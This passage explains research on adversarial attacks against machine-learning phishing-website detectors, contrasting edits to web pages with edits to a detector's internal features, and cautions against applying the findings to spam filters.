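Every change in these experiments was an edit to text that a filter could receive. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) directly compared changes to phishing websites with changes to a detector's internal description of them. Its percentages can't be applied to spam filters because it studied websites, not message text.

A phishing website detector first converts a page into a list of features, such as the length of its address or the number of links to other sites, and a classifier labels that list. A phisher can alter the page's address or code, but altering the features directly requires access to the detector's own processing after the conversion. Changing a spam filter's embeddings directly requires the same kind of access.

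Yuan and colleagues built 18 detectors and tested each against 12 attacks. They based the most realistic attacks on what a typical phisher would bother to do. Phishing is cheap and most attempts fail, so few phishers would spend weeks reverse-engineering a detector. These attacks degraded detection by 3–10%, a statistically significant amount, though some detectors showed no significant change (p = 0.22). Yuan and colleagues call those detectors immune, but the effect could also have been too small for the test to detect.

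Yuan and colleagues then let the attacker change the page and the features at the same time, and the detection rate could fall from 0.95 to 0. They consider such attacks possible because someone with access to the detector's internal processing could carry them out. But that access is hard to get, and an attacker who has it can do much more than a phisher who can only edit a web page.
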